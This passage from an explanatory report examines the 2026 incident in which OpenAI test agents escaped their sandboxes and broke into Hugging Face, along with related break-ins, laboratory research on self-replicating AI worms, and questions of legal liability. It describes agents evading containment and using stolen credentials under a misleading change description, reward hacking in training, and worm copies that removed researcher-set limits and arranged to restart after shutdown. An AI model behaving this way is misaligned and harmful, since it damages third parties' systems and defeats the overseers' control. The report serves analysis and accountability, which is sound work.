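The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make the deception clear. According to a second analysis, the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

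A chain of thought may also leave out some of what influenced an action. If an agent writes that it is breaking a rule, that is good evidence that it considered the rule, but the absence of any mention of deceiving people is much weaker evidence that it wasn't doing so.

OpenAI controlled what the investigators could look at and publish. It set the period they could examine, agreed on the questions in advance, could remove non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The period officially began on 26 June, but nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

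A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation on such terms, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices. Their factual findings may well be unaffected, but the mild tone is not evidence that the incident was minor.

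### Anthropic's tests and the British runs

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Two of the three had not noticed. A malicious software package from the tests had run on 15 systems.

Those two organisations would not have known there was anything to attribute if Anthropic had stayed silent. Hugging Face detected its intruder, so it would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had never come forward. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends heavily on how carefully developers search their test logs and whether they publish what they find.

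If a practice network is misconfigured so that it connects to the real internet, an agent ordered to attack it may hit a real company while doing roughly what it was told. This does not excuse the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and had to break through a barrier to get it, and many of them wrote that what they were doing was out of scope.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs, though several actions may have come from the same run. The rate depends on the institute's own tests and its definition of "unsanctioned", so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for OpenAI's test because OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it started.

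These incidents are easy to confuse, but OpenAI later described those involving the institute and the company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They do have something in common with that attack, since Wijk and colleagues, who link to the institute's report, mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

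### Rogue AI or human error

The press has described the Hugging Face attack both as the work of a rogue AI and as a failure by the people in charge of the test. The second description has a good deal of support in OpenAI's own chronology:

- On 26 May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
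- On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal software store. The next day responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

Agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives a similar account and also blames gaps in monitoring and governance.

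Some of the errors originated in training, where OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded its models for this sort of conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run that contributed to the research prototype. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents.

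The test's set-up also made a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and the models attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but even a much smaller effect would suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented most of the trouble.

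These mistakes don't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and nobody at OpenAI had directed them towards another company. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers want) as of security.

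Calling the agents "rogue" is still misleading if it suggests that they had turned against OpenAI for their own purposes. Most of their reasoning was about getting past a test that OpenAI had set them, and they rarely discussed hiding from people. Not all the agents behaved this way either, since tens of thousands were running and only about 1,200 are known to have used the main board.

The two descriptions are compatible if the choice of target and the failure to stop the agents are treated as separate questions. The agents chose Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had created the conditions for an attack and missed several chances to prevent it. Those people did not want the attack, but what they could have foreseen changed over the summer. In early May, it may have been hard to imagine agents leaving notes for each other in a software store. By 7 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents taking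 this same test would seize control of systems they were not supposed to touch. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the test. Restarting it was a new human decision, like the orders that Mirai's operators sent, and the company's records show much of what its staff knew when they made it.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. Perhaps few or none of these were as serious as the attack, but having so many cases makes it harder to treat the underlying behaviour as an outlier.

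Almost all the public evidence of human error comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the quality of its safeguards, its response to the attack and the way the behaviour arose in training. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed, and they concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data, which would let them test OpenAI's explanation.

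## AI-driven worms in the laboratory

Before the attack on Hugging Face, researchers had already built AI programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A conventional worm can use only the methods its author gave it, such as Mirai's password list. In the newer designs, a language model chooses each step after examining the machine it is attacking. Two copies of the same program can therefore behave differently, and either may do something its author never planned.

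*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working AI system on it, which then attacked further servers. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, less than a year later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, was less impressed. He is quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That description is fair, but the planner is the important part for attributing harm.

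### The Toronto worm

The most detailed account of such a worm is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the University of Toronto. It describes a prototype driven by an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The worm needs only one high-end graphics processor (GPU). It runs its model on the machines it has taken over, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. The preprint is still under peer review, and the team withheld much of the design to avoid helping attackers.

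The program around the model divides an attack into eight phases, from finding machines to launching a new copy, and gives the model only the information and tools for the current phase. The model makes a plan, checks it against earlier failures and selects an action in three separate requests. Ready-made tools handle most of the copying, because the model made too many mistakes when it did this alone. If an infected machine has no suitable GPU, the copy there sends its requests to a model running elsewhere. The researchers set the order of work and the goal, which was to take over as many machines as possible. The model worked out how to get into each machine.

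The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time.

| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| It gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| It launched a copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

(The preprint also says that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network. That figure seems to be the share of machines whose flaw it had identified, since 23.1 is 73.8 per cent of 31.3.)

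About 56 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine failed. In two-thirds of those failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm still spread because other copies tried again. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, the chance of taking over a given machine within five attempts would be $1 - 0.56^5$, or about 94 per cent. The worm took over only 70 per cent of machines in a week, which suggests that some were much harder to take over than average.

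The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas Code Red reached half of a far larger population in hours. Infections grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially. A likely reason is that the copies in each run shared a fixed pool of GPUs, which could answer only about ten requests at a time, so new copies added no computing power. A worm that set up its own models as it spread might accelerate. Guan and colleagues tested that setup step separately by giving the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it succeeded in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

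Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm used published descriptions of these flaws and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An analyst who captured a copy of the worm and listed the flaws it could exploit would therefore underestimate what it could do a month later.

The test network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. Guan and colleagues say their results measure how well the worm attacks weak machines, not how well it would find them on a mostly secure network.

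### Limits and features that the author did not choose

On several occasions, a copy of the worm changed a limit that the researchers had written into its code, although nobody had told it to. The worm still could not leave the laboratory, because the researchers had also put barriers outside the virtual machines, where no copy could reach them.

This makes it harder to infer what a worm's author wanted from the limits in its code, as investigators have often done. When analysts found stop dates in Stuxnet, they could treat them as its makers' choices, and the lack of any limit in Witty suggested that its author had not wanted one. If a captured copy of an adaptive worm has no limit, either the author never wrote one or an earlier copy removed it. Investigators might be able to tell which happened by comparing copies from early and late in the outbreak, if they can find any early ones. A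 limit that is still there remains fairly good evidence that somebody wanted it, since adding one is unlikely to help a program infect more machines.

Added features can also suggest an intention that a worm's creators did not have. In two runs, copies arranged to be restarted if somebody shut them down, which the researchers had neither requested nor rewarded. Spafford inferred from a similar feature of the Morris worm that its author wanted it to be hard to stop, but the same inference would be wrong here.

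The Toronto result may also affect how courts judge an author's fault. Someone who now releases such a worm and relies on a limit in its code will find it harder to claim that the loss of that limit was unforeseeable.

In one run, the team mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They left this run out of their averages. Anyone who saw only the infections might have concluded that the team had deliberately given the worm the passwords.

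### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

The Toronto worm needed an expensive GPU somewhere on the network. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether a worm could run on household electronics instead. They conclude that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Such a worm would have no central point to switch off, although its numbers might take days to double.

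The study tested the parts of this process separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers split a model with about 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, so a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that a network as large as the Kimwolf botnet would have only the computing power of 40 specialised AI chips.

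In another test, a model had to spread through eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to analyse its logs in July, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the researchers had made the break-in step trivial by leaving an access point open on every device. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic, quotes the company as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

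GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman say that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

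#### Copies that learn from their predecessors

The researchers also tested whether later copies could benefit from what earlier ones had learned. Each copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, left notes for later copies about what had worked and what had failed when it tried to get an AI model running on a new machine. The success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when copies had these notes, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

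The improvement came from notes that the copies passed on, not from any change to the model. A worm built this way could run the same program in its tenth generation as in its first but behave differently because of notes its author did not write.

#### The charge of exaggeration

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis.

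The charge is partly fair as a criticism of how Anthropic presented the study. The headline is about doing without a data centre, but the only model that completed the sequence in the reported trials was far too large to run on the devices it was attacking. The forecast for the end of the year assumes that a trend will continue. Anthropic also sells AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate open-weight competitors. But Anthropic states the main limitations in the post, and the results still show that several parts of such a worm work separately.

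In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the 2017 study of Mirai, says "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer because the tests did not show a program copying itself whole to a new machine and running there. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, investigators might find something more like Mirai's command servers than a self-contained worm. He also thinks AI would mainly take over the work of adapting malware to new devices, which people already do by hand.

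Nobody in this debate cites a confirmed outbreak outside a laboratory. 24 часа reports Anthropic as saying that a fully autonomous self-replicating AI does not yet exist, and in October Bailey described such systems as still in the future. The nearest known case is probably a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In Guan and colleagues' summary, an AI model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people still made four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

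### Which forensic methods would still work

Nobody has tested how well investigators could reconstruct an outbreak of an adaptive worm, so any answer has to be inferred from the designs and from earlier cases.

Replaying a worm's choices is probably the forensic method that AI would weaken most. Researchers could reconstruct Witty's packets because a fixed formula determined each one. A language model's next step depends on its weights, everything it has just read from the target machine and, usually, chance. Even with the right model, investigators would need the exact text it had been given, its settings and the random numbers used. Without these, investigators could run the model many times in a similar situation and measure how often it took the same action. The results would show whether the action was typical of the model, but not whether the model had taken it on a particular day.

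Unusual behaviour would also be weaker evidence of a person's involvement. Patient zero in the Witty outbreak stood out because it broke the rules that every other copy followed. If each copy adapts its behaviour as it spreads, one that behaves strangely may only be responding to an unusual machine. A person could therefore control a few copies by hand without being noticed.

Comparing the code left on two machines could give the wrong answer about whether the same worm infected both. An adaptive worm writes new attack code for each target, so two copies of it may leave quite different code, while unrelated worms that use the same model may leave similar code. The program around the model should be a better guide because the worm carries it from machine to machine, but copies of the worm can edit that program too.

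Other evidence may survive:

- **Model files.** Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm to leave a noticeable trail on the network, including deliveries of files several gigabytes in size, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The files would identify the model, but if anyone can download it they would say little about who released the worm.
- **Instructions.** Somebody has to tell the model what to do, probably in ordinary language. If an early copy survives, its instructions could state the author's goal more plainly than Morris's code ever did, though an author could also write misleading ones.
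- **Saved records.** The Toronto worm keeps notes on each target, including the commands it tried and what went wrong. Notes handed from one generation to the next could reveal the order of infection, much as Stuxnet's internal list did.
- **Requests for computing power.** In the main Toronto runs, copies passed their requests back through the machines that had infected them, all the way to the first one. Traffic logs from such an outbreak could lead to patient zero. The full design can also redirect requests to other GPUs, which would blur the trail.

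Investigators could not rely on the worm's own logs, because its copies could rewrite the program that produced them. After each run, Guan and colleagues logged in to every machine from outside, looked for running copies and other physical traces, and counted an infection only when this evidence agreed with the logs. They could do this because they owned all 33 machines and had set up the logging in advance. They had also chosen not to give the worm any means of hiding, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to clean logs and disguise traffic.

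## Whether the worm precedents fit an AI acting on its own

Even a complete record of what an AI agent did would not settle who should be held responsible for it. After the attack on Hugging Face, several people turned to the Morris worm for guidance. On 3 August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and how the attack differed from the worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

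The main difference is that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI did. That difference may decide a case under the CFAA, but it matters much less in a negligence suit, which depends on whether the company should have foreseen the attack.

### The case for the comparison

People compare the two incidents for different reasons. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, was talking about importance when he called the attack a "watershed moment", as quoted in Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay by a writer on the history of hacking, draws a lesson about institutions. The worm led to the founding of CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University that began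 with four part-time workers. Building trust between such teams around the world then took about 15 years, and the essay argues that work on an equivalent for AI agents should start now.

By March 2026, other researchers were citing Morris and NotPetya as evidence that hacking operations often reach further than their operators expect, and warning that people could lose control of highly autonomous AI hackers. The attack in July supports that warning. But NotPetya is little help in assigning blame for the attack, because its operators meant to destroy data and probably misjudged only how far the destruction would spread.

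Schneier's comparison is the one about blame. Morris and OpenAI both started their software deliberately, to learn or show something about security, and neither seems to have wanted the harm that followed. In both cases the software found its victims without their direction. The Second Circuit still treated the worm's break-ins as Morris's acts, including those at computers he had not picked. Silicon Prairies reports that Cornell's commission thought Morris probably did not intend chaos but found "reckless disregard" for the consequences, which is close to what OpenAI's critics now allege.

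### Access that nobody at OpenAI ordered

A reader replied to Schneier that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The point about Morris is half right, because prosecutors proved that he intended to access the computers but did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

OpenAI had told its agents to use only a specified flaw in each test program, and it intended their sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Congress required "intentional" access in 1986 partly to protect people who open someone else's files by accident, and an AI company could claim the same protection. Anthropic could make a similar argument about its own tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access. The staff who ran those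 tests presumably believed the models could reach only practice machines.

A second difference is that a worm follows rules that somebody wrote, while OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to get into Hugging Face. But someone who tells an agent to hack a bank intends the break-in even if he doesn't know how the agent will do it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, treats an agent used this way as a tool, much like ordinary software. The agent's choice of method affects a person's guilt mainly when it leads to a crime or a victim that the person did not have in mind.

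The agents also left written reasoning, in which some acknowledged that they had no permission. This is the clearest evidence of deliberate trespass, and it would count strongly against an employee who had written it. But no court can convict the agents, because criminal law does not treat an AI system as a person who can form an intent. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, as doubting that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human.

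### The CFAA's offences applied to a developer

Four offences in the statute could apply to an attack like this one:

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind | Difficulty in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorization | No sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the access |
| Intentional damage | Knowing transmission of a program, and intent to damage | No sign that anyone knew of the transmission or wanted damage |
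| Reckless damage | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage | Recklessness is arguable, intentional access much less so |
| Damage and loss | Intentional access only | The same problem with access |

Lawyers disagree most about reckless damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a model whose task is to exploit software flaws, with its safeguards deliberately turned off and some connection to the outside, could amount to disregarding a known risk. That is a reasonable argument about the damage, but it does not show that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, which the offence also requires.

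The two precedents they cite, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), have the same gap. In *Bowen*, a court found intent adequately alleged after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. Porsche had meant to send the update, just as Morris had meant his worm to enter other machines, and only the damage was unintended.

A prosecutor might argue that the agents' access was OpenAI's own, since the company had started them and given them their tools. The judges in Morris's appeal similarly treated the worm's access as his, but they relied on his having designed it to enter computers where he had no account. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded comparable behaviour in training, which is a much weaker reason to attribute the agents' access to the company.

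Alston & Bird also raise the possibility of wilful blindness, a doctrine under which a court can treat someone who consciously avoids confirming a fact as though he knew it. The doctrine fits the public evidence badly, because OpenAI's staff investigated the alert in June and misjudged what they found. It also substitutes only for knowledge, and the offences based on access require intent.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told the news agency AFP that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This test is far stricter than the one Ballard Spahr's lawyers use. The Model Penal Code treats near-certainty as knowledge, a higher grade of fault than recklessness. OpenAI would almost certainly be acquitted over the July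 attack on Calo's test. Under the code's definition of recklessness, a jury might find that restarting the tests on 7 July was reckless, but prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

Two former Justice Department officials also disagree with each other. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes both. Michael Zweiback thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the hacks, and he expects an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to its developer. Raj's view fits the wording of the statute better.

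Victims can sue under the CFAA too, but they must show that someone violated it, so the same problem arises. The nearest civil case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The trial court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird, the judge focused on the allegation that access continued after Amazon withdrew permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. That reasoning supports holding companies responsible for what their agents do. But the browser was meant to log in to those accounts, so the case is closer to Morris's than to OpenAI's.

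British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. It is unclear whether the act covers someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system that hacks others.

#### Whether prosecutors will try

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It creates no new offence, and "utilizes" suggests a person who uses AI in order to hack. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models intending to commit a crime. That description would exclude OpenAI. The FBI had not announced any investigation by 24 September.

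The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* that on 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have broken into banks' networks. She did not name the banks and had not decided whether to bring charges. There is no public record of criminal charges against an AI developer over any of the 2026 break-ins.

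### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused its losses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expected this to be difficult when he wrote *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* in July. He thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but that doing so might have been reasonable, given the benefits of testing a less constrained model. (Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.) The field also has no settled standard of care, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

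OpenAI's August report made the negligence case easier, because a plaintiff can now focus on how the company responded to agents that had reached the internet in May and to the takeover of its software store in July. When OpenAI reran the test with the set-up it uses in its products, attacks on outside systems fell by more than 99 per cent. That suggests an effective precaution was available, although OpenAI could answer that it learned this only afterwards.

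Vicarious liability would avoid the argument about care, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and supervised them well. Weil says OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. The rule does not apply to an AI agent, because an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own.

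Weil also considers what would happen if the law changed. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable under this test, because its agents were pursuing the high scores it had asked for. But the outside investigators later found that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked, which was not the job OpenAI had given them. A court might therefore have to examine the motives of hundreds of agents.

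#### The argument for strict liability

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti also compares AI models to dangerous animals, but he would hold a tiger's owner responsible for failing to lock the cage, which is closer to negligence. Under Weil's rule, the owner would pay even if the cage had a good lock and the tiger broke it.

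Tokson describes the opposing view, that a court should ask whether the company was careless or the accident was unforeseeable. Another objection is that Weil's argument relies on OpenAI's precautions having failed despite being "not obviously careless", which was easier to believe before the August report. If the company was careless, ordinary negligence law already covers the case, and the argument for strict liability depends more on how hard carelessness is to prove. OpenAI published much of the evidence itself, but another developer might not.

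Strict liability would also not help establish whose agents were responsible. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. A developer that has to pay for every break-in, however careful it was, has less reason to search its records for victims who have not noticed. A strict liability law would probably need a duty to report incidents alongside it.

Some harms would cost more than any developer could pay. Weil would require insurance, but he accepts that some risks are too large or too closely linked to insure. For those, he suggests adding punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose one catastrophe costing $100 billion occurs for every 100 minor escapes, and a developer and its insurers could pay only $20 billion. To make developers bear the other $80 billion in advance, courts would have to add $800 million to the damages for each minor escape. If there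 were one catastrophe for every 10,000 minor escapes, they would have to add $8 million. Nobody knows the real ratio, so it is hard to see how a court could choose an amount.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would adopt part of Weil's approach. They cover cases where an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent about it, the developer would be liable no matter how careful it was.

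### The lawsuits

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST does not claim to have been hacked. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

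California's hacking law may suit such a claim better than the CFAA. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes it "to be accessed". A developer can cause access without carrying it out, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused access.

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI has said that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. That statement would not be a defence in itself under this law. But losing the defence would not prove that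 OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI will probably argue that LASST suffered none.

State officials have brought broader claims. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its suit largely avoids the problem of the agents' intent because it focuses on what people at OpenAI did and said. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the danger its testing poses to the public outweighs the testing's social value.

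International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the injunctions probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

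### Foreseeability, before and after July

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends partly on how specific the prediction has to be. Hardly anyone would have predicted that agents would organise on a message board and break into Hugging Face through its dataset system. It was much easier to predict that agents taking a hacking test would get onto the internet without permission, because some had done so in May. Negligence law generally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, which favours the broader description. A court should still be wary of hindsight, because warnings are easier to recognise after an attack.

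The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of agents escaping. Ignoring a warning may be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI says the managers responsible had not understood the significance of the message board, which fits "missed" better. The state also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is weaker evidence, because a general fear of such attacks does not show that anyone expected this test to cause one.

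OpenAI's private knowledge could matter more than what the public knew. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks. For the Hugging Face case, the useful number is how many of them OpenAI's staff knew about before they restarted the tests on 7 July. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company on 3 August to preserve its records, which may show that number.

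A developer whose agents escape now will find it much harder to claim that it was surprised. Calo says that proving a similar incident foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Mishcon de Reya's lawyers are more cautious, writing that the next organisation in OpenAI's position may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. This affects the whole industry, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed break-ins of their own. Alston & Bird thought intent would be hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, unless the operator had disabled safety controls or ignored earlier warnings.

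OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. The harm seems to have been slight. But if a similar delay led to serious damage, OpenAI could hardly say it had not foreseen an escape. It would have to defend its precautions, including the lack of an automatic stop.

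Repeated incidents could eventually bring a developer closer to knowledge, not just negligence. Suppose a company has learned that one run in 1,000 attacks an outside system, and it starts 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

For ten runs, the chance that an outsider is harmed is about 1 per cent. A company that knew the rate and started the larger test would be practically certain that some outsider would suffer, though it would not know which one. Courts may be reluctant to call this knowledge of a crime, since a construction firm that expects some accidents over many years is not usually treated as having caused them knowingly. Agents that can message each other are also not independent, so a real estimate would be much rougher.

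Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they rely on and who approved it whenever they plan to test a model with fewer safeguards. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also help the prosecution by proving that the company knew of the risk, much as the one-in-seven rule showed that Morris did. The record would help the company only if the precautions were reasonable for the risk it describes and staff took them.
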